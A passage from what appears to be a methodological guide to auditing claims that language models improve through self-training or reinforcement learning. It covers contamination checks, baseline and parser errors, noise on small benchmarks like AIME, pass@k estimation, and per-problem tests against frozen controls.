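3. Search for semantic duplicates with embeddings, and have a language model judge around 100 close matches per problem. Check a sample of its verdicts by hand, and report how many matches it judged and how often it was wrong.
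4. Remove the copies and duplicates from the pool and run the loop again. The difference between the two gains estimates how much they contributed.
5. If there are duplicates in the pretraining data, retraining will usually cost too much. Measure the gain on newer problems and on a control benchmark where the model scores well above chance.

Removing the contaminated problems from the benchmark is not a reliable substitute for the fourth step. On MuSR, the problems without duplicates gained as much as the others, so comparing the two groups would have shown no effect of contamination. The remaining problems may also be harder, since on CodeForces, easy problems were more likely to have duplicates.

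### If the training data are closed

1. Run the partial-prompt test on the base model without a chat template. Run it also on a newer benchmark and on a model from another family.
2. Measure the gain from self-training on problems that are newer than every model in the loop, or that a program has just generated. Match their difficulty to the old benchmark as closely as possible.
3. If the weights are available, repeat the training several times with random rewards. If these runs gain about as much as the real one, the gain didn't depend on the model learning which answers were right.
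4. Use Self-Critique or LaRA only to decide which benchmarks to investigate further.

The first two results are most informative together:

| Completes old problems from partial prompts? | Gains on new problems? | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | About as much as on the old benchmark | Contamination exists but doesn't explain the gain |
| Yes | Much less | Much of the gain is probably better retrieval of memorized answers |
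| No | About as much as on the old benchmark | No sign that contamination matters, though both sets may resemble the pool |
| No | Much less | The pool may contain copies or semantic duplicates of the old benchmark, or the new problems may be too hard |

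## Check the baseline and the noise in average scores

A gain is the difference between two average scores. It can be wrong because the starting score is too low, or because both scores vary by chance. Either can happen on a benchmark the model has never seen.

### When the starting model scores too low

The same weights can get very different scores under different test conditions. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen3-4B, a small model, scored 21.9% on AIME 2024 with its thinking mode off and 72.4% with it on. A developer who measures the starting model with thinking off and then trains it to reason at length could report a gain of up to 50 points for an ability the model already had.

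*Steepest Paths First* (2026) describes a milder case. With a template that turns thinking off, reinforcement learning raised a model's solve rate by 36 percentage points, counting a problem as solved if the model reached the answer with valid reasoning at least once in 192 tries. But the trained model solved no more problems overall than the untrained model did in its normal thinking mode.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025), in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, looked for such errors in seven widely shared papers, including *Spurious Rewards* and Wang and colleagues' one-problem experiment. They compared each paper's starting score with the model's official score or its score on a standardized test. Most of the papers had understated the starting score, and in several the trained model scored lower than the starting model does when tested properly. The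 likely causes of the low starting scores were unsuitable sampling temperatures (which control how random the answers are), short token limits, parsers that missed answers, and prompts without worked examples.

*Spurious Rewards* put Qwen2.5-Math-7B at about 49% on MATH-500 before training. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured 64.3%. The table subtracts the difference from the gains in the paper's first version:

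| Reward | Reported gain in points | Gain over 64.3% |
|---|---|---|
| True answers | 28.8 | 13.5 |
| Majority vote | 26.5 | 11.2 |
| Wrong answers | 24.6 | 9.3 |
| Random | 21.4 | 6.1 |
| Readable format | 16.4 | 1.1 |

The differences between rewards are the same in both columns, but the proportions change. The gain from random rewards is 74% of the gain from true rewards in the first column and 45% in the second.

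A reader of the post objected that a better test might also add 15 points to the trained models' scores, leaving the gains unchanged. Chandak and colleagues agreed that someone should retest both versions, but said the trained models were not public, as far as they knew. Other results suggest that the correction is about right. Hochlehnert and colleagues retested three other models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B with reinforcement learning, which gained between 12.2 and 15.1 points on MATH-500.

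The gain in the one-problem experiment depends even more on the baseline. Wang and colleagues reported that the untrained model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, scored 36.0% on MATH-500 and that training added 37.6 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the same untrained model at 51.7%, which would reduce the gain to 21.9 points. Tu and colleagues measured it at 66.7% on what are probably the same 500 problems, which would reduce the gain to 6.9 points. The 66.7% baseline is also close to the 65.4% from Wang and colleagues' control run with the format reward.

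These two retests differ by 15 points on the same untrained model, so there isn't one correct baseline. The irrelevant prompt in Spurious Rewards works better on the 7B model than the prompt Hochlehnert and colleagues used. An auditor should therefore try the same set of prompts and settings on the untrained and trained models, use validation problems to choose the best combination for each, and compare the models using those choices.

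### Unread, unfinished and missing answers

A parser is the program that finds the final answer in a model's text. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) measured how much of a gain can come from the parser alone. Lyu had models answer multiple-choice questions before and after reinforcement learning on maths, using questions from other subjects, and scored the same text with several parsers.

On 500 science questions from ARC-Challenge, Qwen2.5-7B often ended with a sentence like "The correct answer is B", while its successor put the letter in a marked box. The measured gain ranged from large to negative:

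| What the parser reads | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Only the box | 30.6 |
| The box or an explicitly stated answer (Lyu's parser) | 9.8 |
| The box first, then letters in the text | 1.0 |
| A line beginning "Answer:" | −1.8 |

Lyu's parser probably overstates the gain here, because it missed some of the untrained model's answers. Across four pairs of 7B models, the average gain was 22.5 points with existing parsers and 4.0 with Lyu's, so 82% of the measured gain came from answer format. The share was 77% when language models read a sample of the answers.

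These are not corrections to published results, because Lyu wrote the prompts and applied some parsers to benchmarks that the parsers' developers don't use them for. The effect also depends on the model. For a 32B model that already used the box when asked, the format share was only 2.1%, with a wide margin of error. On MATH-500 and GSM8K, nearly all readable answers from both versions contained a box, so box-only parsers showed almost no false gain.

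When only one parser is available, counting the boxes still helps. Raj, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Outside the Purview of the Reward*, trained a 30B multilingual model whose score on the MATH collection rose by 34.8 points. The share of responses with a boxed answer rose from 55.2% to 91.6%, but accuracy on boxed answers rose only from 91.1% to 92.6%. The extra boxes account for

(0.916 − 0.552) × 91.1 ≈ 33 points

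or 95% of the gain. This doesn't prove that the model already knew the answers, because nobody checked whether the unboxed responses were correct. Some may have been wrong or unfinished.

Parser errors can also favour the model that writes less. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the parser took the last option a response mentioned as its answer. The untrained model tended to give its answer and then explain why the other options were wrong, so the parser often recorded one of those options instead. This gave the finetuned model a false gain of 29.8 points.

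Token limits have a similar effect when training shortens the answers. DeepScaleR-1.5B is a maths model made by training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with reinforcement learning. Tu and colleagues found that its median answer on AIME 2024 was 9,780 tokens, compared with 16,363 for the starting model. A limit of 12,000 tokens would cut off more than half of the starting model's answers but fewer than half of DeepScaleR's.

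Finally, a model can raise its score by guessing instead of declining to answer. On a set of factual questions, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left 2,492 unanswered, while a reasoning model of the same family and size, trained with reinforcement learning, left 63. On the questions both models answered, their accuracy was 17.4% and 17.1%, respectively. If a test counts a missing answer as wrong, lucky guesses on questions the first model left unanswered look like improvement.

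An auditor can check for all of this without retraining if the developers saved the models' answers. For each model, the auditor counts the unfinished, unreadable and missing answers, then rescores all the model's answers with a second parser.

### How noisy is a 30-problem test?

Each AIME set in these benchmarks has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. If a model answers each problem once and gets half of them right, the standard error of its score is

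√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 30) ≈ 0.091, or about 9 points

The standard error is the typical distance between the measured score and the score the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar problems. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the measured score, from roughly 32% to 68%.

Two kinds of chance contribute to this figure. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls them *data noise*, which comes from the choice of problems, and *prediction noise*, which comes from the randomness of the model's answers. Suppose the model has a 90% chance on half the problems and a 10% chance on the rest. Then the standard errors, in points, are:

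| Answers per problem | From sampling answers | From the choice of problems | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 7.3 | 9.1 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 7.3 | 7.5 |
| 64 | 0.7 | 7.3 | 7.3 |

Sampling more answers gives a better estimate of the model's chance of solving each of these 30 problems, but it can't show how the model would do on 30 others. A paper that averages 64 answers per problem and reports an error of 0.7 points has measured the model's score on this year's AIME precisely, but still gives only a very rough estimate of the model's ability at competition maths.

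Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the noise from sampling by running nine models 20 times each. On AIME 2024, scores varied by up to 15 points between runs. The researchers recommend averaging at least ten runs on sets this small. In their later retests, the standard deviation between runs was 4.8 points for the 1.5B DeepSeek distill, close to the 5.5 in the first row.

Scores also depend on how the test is run. When the same models were run on five computing clusters, their AIME 2024 scores differed by up to 8 points for one model and 6 for another, even after averaging over several runs. Changing the temperature moved scores by up to 15 points. Switching between two evaluation programs didn't change one model's score but lowered the other's from 22.2% to 17.7%. Each figure is an average of only three runs, so this difference may be chance.

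### Compare the models on the same problems

Most of the noise from the choice of problems cancels out when both models take the same test, because a hard set lowers both scores. To benefit from this, the auditor calculates the gain on each problem and then uses

standard error of the gain = standard deviation of the per-problem gains ÷ √(number of problems)

Suppose training raises the model in the last table from 10% to 20% on the hard problems and from 90% to 95% on the easy ones, an average gain of 7.5 points. With 64 answers per problem, the paired calculation gives a standard error of 1.1 points, so the gain is clear. Treating the scores before and after training as unrelated gives a standard error of about 10 points, which makes the same gain look like noise.

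Real training is less even. If the per-problem gains had a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error would be 3.7, and a gain of 7.5 would be just over two standard errors. Pairing also requires results for every problem, which is one reason Chandak and colleagues ask researchers to publish individual answers and not only averages. (The per-problem results are useful for more than this, and the next section examines them with a frozen control.)

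### Repeat the training as well as the test

Neither more answers nor pairing shows what would have happened if the developers had trained the model again. A training seed is the number that starts the random choices in a run, such as the order of the prompts and the answers the model samples, so different seeds produce different models. The 20 runs by Hochlehnert and colleagues used different *evaluation* seeds on the same finished models, so they don't measure this variation.

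The variation between seeds can be large. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), two runs that differed only in their seed scored up to 2.1 points apart on most benchmarks and 4.0 points apart on GPQA. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports an effect on a model's behaviour that was positive with two seeds and negative with a third.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) calculates how many runs a comparison of two training methods needs. A 5-point difference takes 16 runs of each method, and a 2-point difference about 100. These figures fit the usual formula for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference,

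runs per method ≈ 16 × (standard deviation between runs ÷ difference)²

with a standard deviation of 5 points. A claim of self-improvement needs about half as many, because it compares the trained models with one fixed starting model. That still means about 50 runs for a gain of 2 points, which hardly anyone can afford.

Averaging over many benchmarks makes the problem much easier to manage. *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026) compared a new training method with an existing one on 14 benchmarks, using the same three seeds for both. The new method's average score was higher by 3.2, 3.7 and 2.5 points on the three seeds. Scores varied by only about 0.3 points between seeds, so three pairs were enough to give a 95% interval of 1.6 to 4.7 points for the average lead.

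### Which gains survived retesting

Hochlehnert and colleagues retested published reasoning models on six maths benchmarks. They used one type of rented GPU, one evaluation program, suitable templates and the best sampling settings for each model. They ran the AIME and AMC tests ten times and the others three times. The token limit was 32,768, or 4,096 for the Qwen2.5-Math models, which can't handle longer texts. The table gives each model's gain over its own starting model, in points:

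| Starting model | Trained model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek distill, 1.5B | Open-RS3 | 1.0 | 2.4 | −0.7 |
| | STILL-3 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| | II-Thought | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| | FastCuRL | 7.6 | 4.7 | 3.0 |
| | DeepScaleR | 8.3 | 8.0 | 2.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | SimpleRL-Zoo | 2.0 | 2.0 | 12.6 |
| | LIMR | 10.0 | −0.9 | 12.2 |
| | Oat-Zero | 7.3 | 0.1 | 15.1 |
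| Qwen2.5-7B | Open Reasoner Zero | 16.4 | 15.7 | 19.3 |

Among the models trained from the DeepSeek distill, only DeepScaleR showed robust, significant gains. The models trained from Qwen base models gained significantly, but most still scored below Qwen's own instruction-tuned models. Open Reasoner Zero was the exception, and beat its instruction-tuned counterpart on five of the six benchmarks.

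Their verdict on the distilled models is a little too harsh. They point out that the improvements on AIME 2024 fall within the range of the starting model's scores. But that range comes from single runs, and an average of ten runs is about three times as precise. FastCuRL's gain of 4.7 points on AIME 2025 has a standard error of about 2.0, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain it. STILL-3's gain of 6.0 points on AIME 2024, with a standard error of 2.3, also looks real, but Tu and colleagues found a gain of only 0.3 points when they retested STILL-3 and its starting model with 32 answers per problem.

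LIMR gained 10.0 points on AIME 2024 and Oat-Zero gained 7.3, but both gained almost nothing on AIME 2025. Hochlehnert and colleagues attribute this to overfitting by reinforcement learning. Contamination is at least as likely an explanation for these two, because their starting model had apparently memorized some of the AIME 2024 problems. The 2025 set was also harder for the starting model, which scored 8.7% on it compared with 20.7% on the 2024 set, so fewer of the 2025 problems may have been within its reach.

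They found that supervised finetuning generalized better to AIME 2025. But the finetuned models learned from solutions written by stronger models, so this result isn't evidence about self-training.

Tu and colleagues compared published scores with their own retests, which used the same parser and similar prompts for every model and averaged 32 answers per problem. The AIME 2024 results were:

| Model | Reported | Retested | Difference |
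|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3-1.5B | 46.7% | 30.9% | 15.8 |
| STILL-3-1.5B | 39.3% | 31.5% | 7.9 |
| Polaris-7B | 72.6% | 66.5% | 6.1 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 43.1% | 38.5% | 4.6 |
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-1.5B | 48.1% | 45.6% | 2.5 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 78.6% | 77.3% | 1.3 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 50.0% | 51.6% | −1.6 |

Among the other benchmarks, Nemotron's reported score was 8.7 points higher than the retest on Minerva, a set of science and maths problems, and 6.4 points lower on AMC. Of the 14 scores checked, eight were higher than the retest and six were lower. Some of the reported scores used different sampling settings or numbers of answers from the retest, so a difference doesn't necessarily mean someone made a mistake.

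The gains of these trained models also depend on the starting score. Tu and colleagues measured the 1.5B distill at 31.2% on AIME 2024. With that baseline, Open-RS3's gain disappears, while most of DeepScaleR's remains. They accept that reinforcement learning works on problems with checkable answers, and argue only that researchers should treat claims of better reasoning as provisional until they have matched the test conditions and checked for contamination.

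DeepScaleR is the best example of a gain that survives. It scored higher than its starting model on all six benchmarks in both retests:

| Benchmark | Gain, Hochlehnert and colleagues | Gain, Tu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 8.3 | 7.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 8.0 | 6.5 |
| AMC 2023 | 4.7 | 8.1 |
| MATH | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| Minerva | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 3.1 | 7.4 |

The gain on AIME 2025 is about as large as on AIME 2024, so memorized problems are unlikely to explain it, but it is less clear how much of the gain is new ability. In a separate comparison by Hochlehnert and colleagues, pass@1 rose by 9.0 points on AIME 2024 and 4.4 on AIME 2025, while pass@10 rose by only 0.2 and 2.2, which looks mostly like sharpening. Both teams tested the same released model, so their agreement confirms that this model improved, but not that retraining with a different seed would work as well.

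## Check which individual problems were gained and lost

DeepScaleR's average score rose in both retests, but an average can't show whether a model solves new problems or solves old ones more reliably. Suppose a test has ten problems. Before training, the model solves eight of them half the time and never solves the other two, so its average is 40%. Very different changes can raise that average to 50%:

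| | The eight problems | The two problems | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% each | 0% each | 40% |
| After: more reliable | 62.5% each | 0% each | 50% |
| After: new problems solved | 50% each | 50% each | 50% |
| After: some problems lost | Five at 100%, three at 0% | 0% each | 50% |

To tell these apart, an auditor has to sample many answers to every problem before and after training and compare the results problem by problem.

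### Estimate pass@k

The usual measure of what a model can solve at all is pass@k for a large k. Lambert, in *Lecture 12*, part of a course on training language models, explains why two obvious ways of estimating it work badly. Sampling exactly k answers and checking whether any is correct gives either 0 or 1 for each problem, which is very noisy. Sampling a few answers and putting the fraction correct, p, into 1 − (1 − p)^k is biased. The standard method is to sample n answers, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones, and calculate

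pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, so the fraction is the chance that k answers drawn from the n are all wrong. For example, if 2 of 10 answers are correct, the estimate of pass@5 is

1 − C(8, 5) ÷ C(10, 5) = 1 − 56 ÷ 252 ≈ 78%

The biased formula would give 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. The auditor averages the estimates over all problems. A higher sampling temperature can also lower pass@1 and raise pass@100.

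### Evidence that training only sharpens

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, define sharpening more formally as any process that shifts a model towards the answers it is most certain of, by some measure of its own. This can raise accuracy because a model is often more certain of its better answers. The best answers may be hard to find by sampling, and self-training makes them more likely on the first try. On this account, training makes it easier to get out knowledge the model already had.

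The best-known evidence for sharpening comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared models before and after reinforcement learning on maths, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one try per problem, but the untrained models overtook them as the number of tries (k) rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, an untrained 32B model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at k = 128. These models had trained on true solutions, so bad self-grading can't explain the result.

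Before training, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once. After training, it solved 19 at least once, all of them among the original 23. In a sample of programming problems, a related model solved 23 before training and 20 after, losing four and gaining one.

With so many tries, some correct answers will be lucky guesses. A model guessing at random among the 1,000 possible AIME answers would have about a 64% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 1,024 tries. Yue and colleagues therefore removed problems that seemed easy to guess, then read the reasoning on the AIME problems that each model solved in fewer than 5% of its tries. The untrained model gave sound reasoning at least once on five of six such problems (they left out a seventh as ambiguous), and the trained model did so on four of six. Programs that pass a full set of tests are nearly impossible to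 guess, and the pass@k curves for programming looked much like those for math.

Less variety in the answers explains only part of the decline. Even when Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its answers were as varied as the untrained model's, the trained model still fell behind the untrained one at large k.

### Sharpening can carry over to fresh prompts

It is tempting to read "only sharpening" as "only overfitting", but these are separate questions. Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems from a collection called Omni-MATH and tested it on those problems and on 821 others from the same collection:

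| Training steps | Pool, pass@1 | Fresh problems, pass@1 | Pool, pass@256 | Fresh problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 67.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 66.3% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 65.3% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 64.3% | 63.9% |

In the first 150 steps, or about ten passes over the pool, pass@1 rose by 16.2 points on the pool and 14.9 on fresh problems, while pass@256 fell slightly on both. This sharpening generalized almost completely. The next 300 steps added 16.4 points of pass@1 on the pool but only 3.2 on fresh problems, so most of the later gain was specific to the pool. By the end, pass@256 on fresh problems had fallen by 5.2 points.

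Conversely, a model can memorize the answer to a pool problem it could never solve before. It has then gained a new problem, but this won't help it with any other. An auditor therefore needs to check whether each gain carries over to fresh prompts and whether the model could already solve those problems occasionally.

Sharpening alone could also raise single-try accuracy much further. At step 150, the trained model solved 25.1% of the fresh problems in one try, while the untrained model solved 69.1% of them within 256 tries. Five other reinforcement learning methods also left gaps of over 40 points.

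### Evidence for new ability

*ProRL* (2025), by Liu, Diao and colleagues, argues that reinforcement learning does expand what a model can solve if it goes on long enough, a possibility Yue and colleagues had left open.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Yuan, Chen et al., 2026) argues that a model can learn something new even as its pass@256 falls. In the paper's experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote eight answers to each training problem. If even one is correct, the model's success rate on that problem is probably around 1/8, which makes its pass@256 1 − (7/8)^256, or effectively 1. Further training on the problem can't raise that figure, but it narrows the model's range of answers, which can lower pass@256 on other problems. Most of the training goes to problems like this, so overall pass@256 can fall even if the model learns to solve some new problems.

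They found both effects when they tracked individual problems. Some problems that the untrained model had failed 256 times became solvable early in training, while a larger number that it had solved became unsolvable. Training for too long made the losses worse. Between the fifth and twentieth pass over the pool, average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

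Their stronger evidence comes from varying the training problems. When they trained only on problems where all eight answers were wrong, pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the untrained model's. Training on problems with more correct answers lowered it, and the decline grew with the success rate. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't have to narrow the range of problems a model can solve. But the model could probably already sometimes solve many of the problems it failed eight times, because a model that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail eight times in a row 66% of the time.

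*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers an explanation that combines the two positions. Sharpening the single steps that a model can already do can enable it to solve a long problem that it practically never solved before. For example, a model that gets each of ten steps right half the time solves the whole problem about once in 1,000 tries. At 80% per step, it solves the problem 11% of the time.

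Some 2026 results show clearer expansion of a model's abilities with outside help. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that finds problems at or beyond the limit of what a model can solve, gives the model a teacher's guidance on them, and then uses reinforcement learning to consolidate what it learned. This raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. Because new reasoning came from the teacher, the result doesn't show that a model can expand its abilities by itself.

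The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) concludes that the effect of training depends on how close the model already is to solving the task. Training reinforces existing behaviour on tasks the model often solves, and may produce new behaviour on tasks near the limit of its ability. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) notes that models may learn to combine skills from pretraining, but that it is unclear how far they can learn completely new ones.

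Part of the disagreement is about words. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 tries on average, there is about a 90% chance that it will fail all 1,024 tries in a test and the problem will look unsolvable. So it is safer to say that a model didn't solve a problem in a given number of tries than that it couldn't.

### The expansion rate

Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Beyond*, turned this debate into a measurement. They define

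expansion rate = problems solved only by the trained model ÷ all problems in the test

where "solved" means at least one correct answer in k tries. They also define a shrinkage rate for problems that only the untrained model solved. Suppose the untrained model solves 70 of 100 problems, and the trained model loses seven of these and gains five others. Pass@k falls by 2 points, but the expansion rate is 5% and the shrinkage rate is 7%.

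Their benchmark consists of 181 high-school competition problems, each of which at least one of the small open models they tested had failed 1,024 times. A stronger model had reproduced every reference answer, which makes errors in the answer key less likely. Each trained model takes only the problems that its own starting model failed, so every problem it solves counts as expansion:

| Trained model | Training | Unsolved before | Solved after | Expansion rate |
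|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 6 | 5.2% |
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-1.5B, version 1 | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 9 | 7.8% |
| The same, version 2 | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 11 | 9.6% |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | Reinforcement learning | 99 | 21 | 21.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | Solutions from a stronger model | 112 | 66 | 58.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | Solutions from a stronger model | 116 | 77 | 66.4% |

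The two Nemotron models come from *ProRL*, so prolonged training added at most a few of these problems. The even longer training of version 2 added only two more. Skywork-OR1 did better, perhaps because its training encouraged more varied answers. Learning from a stronger model worked far better than any of these, but the comparison is loose because the starting models and training set-ups differed.

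The benchmark draws its problems from two collections that developers use for reinforcement learning, one of which is DeepScaleR's own. DeepScaleR may therefore have trained on some of the benchmark problems, in which case its six new solutions are partly a G_pool.

Chance can also produce expansion. If a model's true success rate on a problem is one in 1,000, it has a 36% chance of failing 1,024 times in a row and a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 1,024 tries. That success would not show a new ability, even if the model had trained between the two sets of tries.

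### An untrained model that seems to improve

Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, measured how large this effect is. They put an untrained copy of Qwen3-8B, a *frozen control*, through the same evaluations as their trained models, with 128 answers per problem each time. In one evaluation it failed every try on 25 of the 60 problems from AIME 2025 and 2026. In the next, it solved seven of the 25. Nothing had changed in the model, but its expansion rate was 28%. (Xu and colleagues divide by the problems that the untrained model didn't reach, instead of by all problems.)

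Each of the seven had exactly one correct answer in 128, so an obvious remedy is to require at least two. In this comparison, that brings the false expansion rate down to zero. But Xu and colleagues had 11 separate evaluations of the untrained model, because each of their training runs began with one. These make 110 before-and-after pairs, and the average over all of them tells a different story:

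| Correct answers required | Frozen, one pair | Frozen, average of 110 pairs | Majority-vote training | Training on a teacher's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.0% | 17.6% | 14.3% | 54.5% |
| 2 | 0% | 5.8% | 4.8% | 50.0% |
| 3 | 0% | 2.3% | 0% | 45.5% |
| 5 | 0% | 0.3% | 0% | 36.4% |

The 4.8% for majority-vote training is below the frozen model's average of 5.8% by the same rule. A researcher with only one frozen pair would have concluded that the 4.8% was real expansion.

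### Compare each problem with a pooled baseline

Xu and colleagues replaced the expansion rate with a separate test for each problem. They combined the 11 evaluations into one baseline of 11 × 128 = 1,408 answers per problem, and used Fisher's exact test to calculate how likely the trained model's number of correct answers would be if its success rate hadn't risen.

For a problem with no correct answers in the baseline, the calculation is short. If a trained model gets one of 128 right, there is one correct answer among 1,536 in total, and the chance that it falls in the trained model's 128 is 128 ÷ 1,536, or 8.3%. If it gets two right, the chance that both do is

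(128 × 127) ÷ (1,536 × 1,535) ≈ 0.7%

One correct answer could easily be luck, but two are fairly strong evidence of improvement. Testing 60 problems gives 60 chances of a false alarm, so the researchers also applied a standard correction meant to keep false alarms to about 5% of the flagged problems. As a check, they treated each of the 11 frozen evaluations in turn as if it came from the trained model, and the test flagged no problems.

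They used this test to compare three ways of choosing training answers. The model trained for three rounds on 256 problems per round, and the answers came from its own majority vote, from its own attempts that matched the answer key (as in STaR), or from gpt-oss-120b, a much larger OpenAI model. They used the same supply of problems for each method, all separate from the test problems, and kept a similar number of answers. They also tried reinforcement learning with the majority vote as the reward. The last three columns show how many problems improved, grouped by how often the untrained model solved them in 1,408 tries:

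| Source of the answers | Change in accuracy, points | Never solved (10) | Solved 1–5 times (12) | Solved more often (38) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, seed 0 | 3.3 | 0 | 2 | 17 |
| Majority vote, seed 1 | −1.5 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Majority vote, seed 2 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Answer key (STaR) | 1.8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Teacher, seed 0 | 13.0 | 3 | 7 | 26 |
| Teacher, seed 1 | 14.7 | 4 | 7 | 26 |
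| Teacher, seed 2 | 15.8 | 2 | 6 | 25 |
| Majority vote, reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| Frozen control | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the 22 problems that the untrained model solved at most five times, training on the teacher's answers improved 8 to 11, and self-training improved 0 to 2. This difference is far too large to be due to chance. Most of the problems that self-training improved were ones the model already solved more often, as the sharpening account predicts.

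The evidence is weaker for the ten problems the untrained model never solved, which matter most for a claim of new ability. The teacher-trained models together improved on five of them and the self-trained models on two, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference was also not significant on the ten rarely solved or unsolved problems from AIME 2026, the only test problems certain to be newer than the model.

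The teacher-trained models improved more overall, but that doesn't explain their advantage on the 22 hardest problems. Xu and colleagues used a regression to compare how much more the odds of a correct answer rose on those problems than on the others. This extra rise was about 6.8 times as large with the teacher as with STaR. They conclude that self-training raised the odds on all problems by about the same factor. Their figures don't quite support this, because STaR also raised the odds about 3.2 times as much on the hardest problems as on the others. Self-training seems to have helped with hard problems too, but too little for the test to detect on most of them.

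The test could have missed small improvements. It has an 80% chance of detecting a rise in a problem's solve rate from zero to 2.4%, but only a 37% chance if the rate rises to 1%.

The training was also short, and most of the problems were easy for the model. Three rounds came to about 270 updates of a small set of added weights, and Qwen3-8B could already solve most of the training problems (STaR found a correct answer to about 90% of them in early tests and to at least 80% in these runs). A model that trains only on problems it can already solve is unlikely to learn to solve much harder ones. The results show that this kind of short self-training did little for hard problems in one model. They don't rule out gains from longer training or from loops that generate increasingly difficult problems.

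### Problems lost while the average rises

AIME is almost useless for measuring losses, because Qwen3-8B solved only eight of the 60 problems often enough for a later drop to count as a loss. Xu and colleagues therefore built a second test of 1,163 problems that the model solved about half the time. They counted a problem as solved before training if at least 50% of the model's 128 answers were correct. A solved problem counted as lost if it then fell below 41%, and an unsolved problem counted as gained if it reached 59%. These margins keep small random changes from counting.

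| | Average accuracy | Problems gained | Problems lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | 55.0% to 60.6% | 149 | 106 |
| Majority vote | 55.0% to 59.0% | 145 | 88 |
| Frozen control (median) | – | 10 | 8 |

STaR raised the average by 5.6 points, but the model lost 106 of the 711 problems it had solved before, about 15%. The frozen control lost 8, so chance explains little of the loss. On 58 of the 106 lost problems, accuracy fell by more than 23.4 points, the largest change on any problem in 20 comparisons of the frozen model with itself.

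The model may still be able to solve a "lost" problem, since its success rate may have only dropped from, say, 60% to 35%. Losses would also be rarer on an ordinary test, because Xu and colleagues chose problems that the model could easily get either right or wrong. The problems come from the MATH training set, which Qwen3-8B had almost certainly seen in pretraining, so it may have lost some memorized answers rather than the ability to work them out.

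### Other ways to measure this wrongly

*Phantom Gains* lists seven measurement failures. Two are described above: treating one correct answer as a new ability, and relying on a single comparison of the frozen model. The other five also led to false conclusions in the study's own data:

- Judging each problem by one answer made the frozen model appear to lose nine of 200 MATH-500 problems and gain six, even at temperature 0, where a model should always give the same answer. With 128 answers per problem, it lost one and gained none. The main cause was that the server handled many requests at once, which slightly changes the calculations. Sending requests one at a time cut the number of changed verdicts from 16 to 4.
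- A fixed token limit made the teacher's method look the most destructive, with 177 problems lost. The model had picked up the teacher's long-winded style, and the share of its answers that the limit cut off rose from 16.5% to 65.3% after one round. Among finished answers, accuracy rose from 65.6% to 84.5%, though this probably overstates the gain, since easier problems are more likely to be finished.
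- A pilot with 112 problems produced only 24 gains and losses in total. Xu and colleagues calculated that they needed about 249 per method to detect the difference they had seen between STaR and majority voting.
- One training run gave the wrong impression of majority voting. On the same 175 problems, it lost 0.55 problems for each one gained with the first seed, but 1.53 and 1.33 with the next two. STaR lost between 0.45 and 0.74.
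- Ten harmful requests seemed to show that self-training had made the model 10 points less likely to refuse. The drop disappeared with 50 requests. Even then, three repeats of the test on the same majority-vote model showed changes of −1.5, −11.5 and −0.5 points, so the test could only rule out changes larger than about 11 points.

The reinforcement learning runs show why an auditor can't rely on the training signal instead. All three collapsed into endless repetition on AIME, after one, two and three rounds. In one run, accuracy rose from 18.3% to 29.5%, then fell to 9.0% in the next round, when the token limit cut off 96% of the answers. Over the same two rounds, the accuracy of the majority vote on the training problems rose from 77.9% to 85.1%.

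### How to run the check

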